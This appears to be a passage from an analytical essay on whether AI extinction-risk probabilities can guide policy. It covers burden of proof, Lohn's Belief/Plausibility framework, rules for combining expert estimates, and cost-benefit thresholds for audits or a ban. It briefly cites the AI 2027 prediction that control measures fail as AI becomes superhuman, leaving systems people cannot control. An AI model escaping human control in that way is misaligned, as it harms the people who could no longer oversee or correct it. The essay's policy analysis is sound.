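Khan's remark is also better evidence for using numbers than against it. Because she gave a figure, experts could see that she meant something very different by optimism than they did. If she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed the difference. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* points out that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that a space agency planning a trip to Mars might act differently in the two cases.

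Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree with him that people can sensibly assign probabilities to one-time events. They object to using these particular probabilities to justify laws, and much of that objection is about who bears the burden of proof.

### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. Those people have to justify their high estimates of extinction risk and answer the suspicion that selection and groupthink have inflated them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why estimates might be too low, because nobody is using low estimates to limit anyone's freedom.

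This rule is reasonable when the person whose freedom it protects endangers only himself. But a company that builds a superintelligence would endanger everyone else too. If a controversial belief that AI is dangerous doesn't justify stopping the company, critics can ask why a controversial belief that AI is safe justifies letting it put them at risk.

The law places the burden of proof differently in different fields. A prosecutor has to prove that a defendant is guilty, but a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Many Americans seem to want AI treated the way new drugs are. In a poll that campaigners published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, and 9% disagreed. Respondents also had to choose between an approach stressing human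 control and one stressing speed, so more neutral questions might have produced a smaller majority.

Which side has the burden of proof is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. A jury may acquit a man it thinks is probably guilty, and the acquittal doesn't make him any less likely to have done it. Similarly, a government could decide that supporters of a ban have not made their case without concluding that the risk is small.

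A government could apply Narayanan and Kapoor's principle without giving up on numbers by requiring a wider margin of benefits over costs. For example, it might restrict AI only if it expected the benefits of doing so to be at least three times the costs. It would still need some estimate of the risk to know whether a measure met that standard.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes using more than one number to describe the risk. He thinks a single probability hides the difference between randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, and ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. Most of our uncertainty about AI is ignorance.

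Suppose we have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. We don't know what is on the other three.

*Belief* is the weight of the evidence for a claim. We have seen three of the six sides, and one has a star, so our Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, or 17%. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against the claim. The other two sides we have seen are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is our ignorance about the three sides we haven't seen. Someone who had to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

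Lohn writes this as three numbers that add up to 1, [C, N, I]. For AI, C is how certain someone is that a catastrophe will happen, N is how certain she is that it won't, and I is her ignorance. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

In ordinary probability, being 80% sure of something means being 20% sure that it is false. But a Belief of 0.8 in a claim doesn't imply a Belief of 0.2 that it is false. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable identifies a man as the murderer. That gives us a Belief of 0.8 that he is guilty, but the other 0.2 is no evidence that he is innocent, because if she is unreliable, we have learned nothing from her either way.

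Two experts can give the same probability of catastrophe with very different amounts of evidence. If experts divide their belief among catastrophe, no catastrophe and uncertainty, one at [0.25, 0.75, 0] would say 25%, and so would one at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because 0.001/0.004 is also 25%. The first is like someone who has seen every side of a four-sided die and found one star. The second is like someone who has seen only four sides of a thousand-sided die and found one star. The Plausibility of a catastrophe, which adds the uncertainty to the belief in catastrophe, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A government that heard only "25%" from both would not know that the second had hardly any evidence.

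Lohn applies this to the concerned and skeptical groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose estimates were 25% and 0.1%. Mathematically, both groups could have had a Belief of just 0.0005, with the concerned group at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the skeptics at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then have agreed about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the concerned group also gave positive reasons for its fears, but nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle it.

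Alexander thinks a probability doesn't need to show how much someone knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin that is biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process with two outcomes labelled heads and tails. The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes. If we want to know how much evidence a person has, we can ask them. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

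Lohn and Alexander differ on how to treat ignorance. Lohn's formula leaves it out of the probability, while Alexander says that someone who knew nothing should answer 50%. If we divided the second expert's ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, her probability would rise from 25% to 49.9%. Neither convention is obviously right, since Lohn's 25% relies on four sides out of a thousand and Alexander's 50% relies on dividing the future into exactly two outcomes. Someone who divided it into extinction, survival under AI control and survival under human control would start at a third. Alexander adds that everyone knows something about AI, if only that most technologies don't destroy the world.

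### Two experts and several answers

When experts disagree, Lohn combines their numbers. In his example, expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. The combined result depends first on what A thinks about the remaining 85% and what B thinks about the remaining 80%.

The two experts might be wholly ignorant about the rest, which makes their assignments [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Each has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. The combined Belief is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, which is higher than either expert's, and the Plausibility is 1.

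Or they might be certain that the rest of the cases end safely, which makes them [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their numbers gives

both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

*Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, so the result is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] and the Belief is 0.03. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the other numbers to sum to 1. The Belief is then 0.03/0.71, or 0.042.

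Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies each expert's certainties by 0.3 and counts the other 0.7 as ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| What the experts' remaining certainty means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| No catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
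| No catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| No catastrophe, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| No catastrophe, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The Belief varies by a factor of ten, mostly because of how we interpret the experts. An expert who says "15% certain" could mean "I have some evidence for this and none against it" or "I think this probably won't happen". Whether we use Dempster's rule or Yager's affects the Belief much less, but it changes the Plausibility a great deal when the experts conflict and neither admits to any ignorance.

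Dempster's rule combines 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which may seem odd. Bayes' rule would give the same answer for two experts who both started at 50% and then found independent evidence that lowered their estimates. Few people start at 50% for human extinction. Suppose both experts had instead started at 1%, and independent evidence had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%. The likelihood ratios would be about 17 and 25, and someone who had both pieces of evidence should end at about 81%. The combined estimate therefore depends heavily on what the experts believed before they saw any evidence.

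Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If A and B have read the same articles, multiplying their numbers counts the articles twice. Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling* for such cases. With two equally weighted experts, we multiply their matching numbers, take the square root of each product, and rescale the results to add up to 1. For the experts who are 30% reliable, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. The resulting Belief lies between the two experts' Beliefs instead of above both. Pooling is usually the better choice for AI researchers' opinions because they share so much of their evidence.

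Lohn accepts that these methods can produce paradoxes. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a 1% chance of a tumour. Dempster's rule discards every combination of diagnoses on which they disagree, so the combined result is a 100% chance of a tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

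He calls the "strange and varied outcomes" of the different rules an important shortcoming, and says that no rule is always best. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are guesses about something unknowable, and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He mainly wants to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, and his two extra questions would probably do that even if nobody used the rules.

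Belief and Plausibility are less helpful for choosing a policy, because a government needs something like a probability to compare a danger with the cost of preventing it. For the expert who has seen four sides of the thousand-sided die, Belief in a catastrophe is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A government that relied on Belief might ignore her, and one that relied on Plausibility would treat almost anything it couldn't rule out as an emergency.

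### When a measure is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes a certain measure, r the share of the risk that the measure would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure. The measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by p × r, so on average it prevents a loss of p × r × L. It is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability that justifies it:

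p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a measure costs 0.1% of the loss from extinction and would remove a tenth of the risk. It is worthwhile if the probability of extinction, p, is greater than 0.001/0.1, or 1%. That threshold is between the tournament medians for extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The expected benefit is three times the cost using the experts' median but less than half the cost using the superforecasters', so a government's decision would depend on which group it trusted.

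In this formula, p should already allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Halving either p or r halves the benefit, yet people argue far more about p. Two people with the same p(doom) can reasonably disagree about a law if one thinks it would hardly work.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does this kind of calculation in dollars. Jones, an economist at Stanford, notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. He compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity.

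His main example has a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. He assumes that money could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In his model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to nothing if the risk is 0.1%. His formula implies that spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

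Jones doesn't claim to know the right inputs, so he also ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The least certain input is how much spending would reduce the risk. Nobody has measured this, and if spending were only a fifth as effective as he assumes in the main example, the best amount would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero. His calculation is strong evidence that a 1% risk would justify large sums if money could reduce it, but it isn't evidence about whether the risk is 1% or whether money would help.

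### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If L is large enough, the formula can justify almost anything. Some people count the loss of future generations as well as everyone alive today. If that made the loss a million times as great, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 1% to one in 100 million, and the government would have to act on any threat it couldn't rule out almost completely. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything we would give up by believing.

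Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, take this problem seriously, although they want governments to do much more about catastrophes. They say that the argument from future people "overshoots", because it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for minuscule reductions in risk. Most voters would not accept that. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which can count only the present generation. Avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of death is then worth about one cent per person at Jones's price for a life, so most far-fetched threats have almost no effect on the analysis.

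Shulman and Thornley think AI still does. They estimate that an American alive today has on average about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. But they get this from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, the largest of which is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of number. Leaving out future people answers the objection about tiny probabilities, but it doesn't make the probability of an AI disaster more reliable.

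Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even without counting future people, a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify steps as drastic as stopping AI development. They see this as a reason to demand good evidence for the 1%. That is sensible, but if the evidence were good, the drastic steps it implied would not be a reason to reject it.

### Restrictions that could add to the risk

A measure might also make a catastrophe more likely. If a government stopped careful companies from building advanced AI, less careful ones elsewhere might build it first. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say the Future of Life Institute's efforts would slow innovation and cede ground to China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

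The formula can account for the chance that a measure backfires if r stands for the net effect. Suppose the measure in the example has a 70% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 30% chance of increasing it by a fifth. The net reduction is 0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 20%, or 1%, and the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If a measure would increase the risk on balance, r is negative and no probability of extinction can justify it. A higher p(doom) would then be a stronger reason to oppose it.

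Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objected that this is a confident prediction about the same uncertain future. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that we can sometimes tell whether a policy will raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is. That is true, but the direction is also hard to judge here, because a restriction could have one effect if other countries joined it and the opposite effect if they ignored it.

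Restrictions would also delay the benefits of AI, and C should include that delay. Jones found in earlier work that if AI would help people live longer, fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking. Someone with a serious illness that AI might cure has a strong reason to oppose a long pause, even if she agrees with Hubinger about the danger.

### Acting while the estimates conflict

A government can act before settling on one estimate by starting with measures that are worthwhile at nearly every estimate. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the $10 million per life.

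| Measure | Cost per American | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | $50 | 2% | 0.025% |
| The measure in the earlier example | $10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| A long ban on superintelligence | $100,000 | 50% | 2% |

With these numbers, the superforecasters' 0.38% justifies the audits but neither of the other two, while the AI experts' 3% justifies all three. Preventing extinction would not justify the audits to someone who put the risk at one in a million, but she might still want them because they could also catch security failures like the one at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

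People with very different expectations of AI have already agreed on some precautions. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the two groups wrote together for Asterisk in November 2025, calls for developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. It also says that nobody should let today's AI systems control data centres or nuclear weapons. Both groups think that very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, although only the *AI 2027* group expects AI to improve itself that quickly.

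A measure that everyone supports may still be too weak. *AI 2027* predicts that most ways of controlling AI will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, unless researchers solve alignment. If that is right, audits and disclosure would be worth having but would not prevent a catastrophe. A ban might prevent one, but its supporters have to defend both a fairly high estimate of the risk and the claim that a ban would work.

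A government that isn't convinced can also prepare for a ban without imposing one. Suppose it puts the risk at 1%, so the ban in the table isn't yet worthwhile. It thinks there is a 10% chance that new evidence next year will raise its estimate to 5%, and that otherwise its estimate will fall slightly. At 5%, the ban would prevent an expected loss of $250,000 per person at a cost of $100,000, a net gain of $150,000. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $15,000 per person, so the government could justify spending up to that much now to be able to impose the ban later. The employees who signed the July letter asked for something similar when they called for tools to control the pace of automated research.

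This ability is more valuable when people know less. The expert who has seen only four sides of the thousand-sided die might change her mind completely after seeing more, while the one who has seen every side of the four-sided die has nothing left to learn. The calculation also assumes that a ban next year would work as well as one today. Waiting for decisive evidence is much less attractive if that evidence is likely to appear only after a company has built a system that people can't control.
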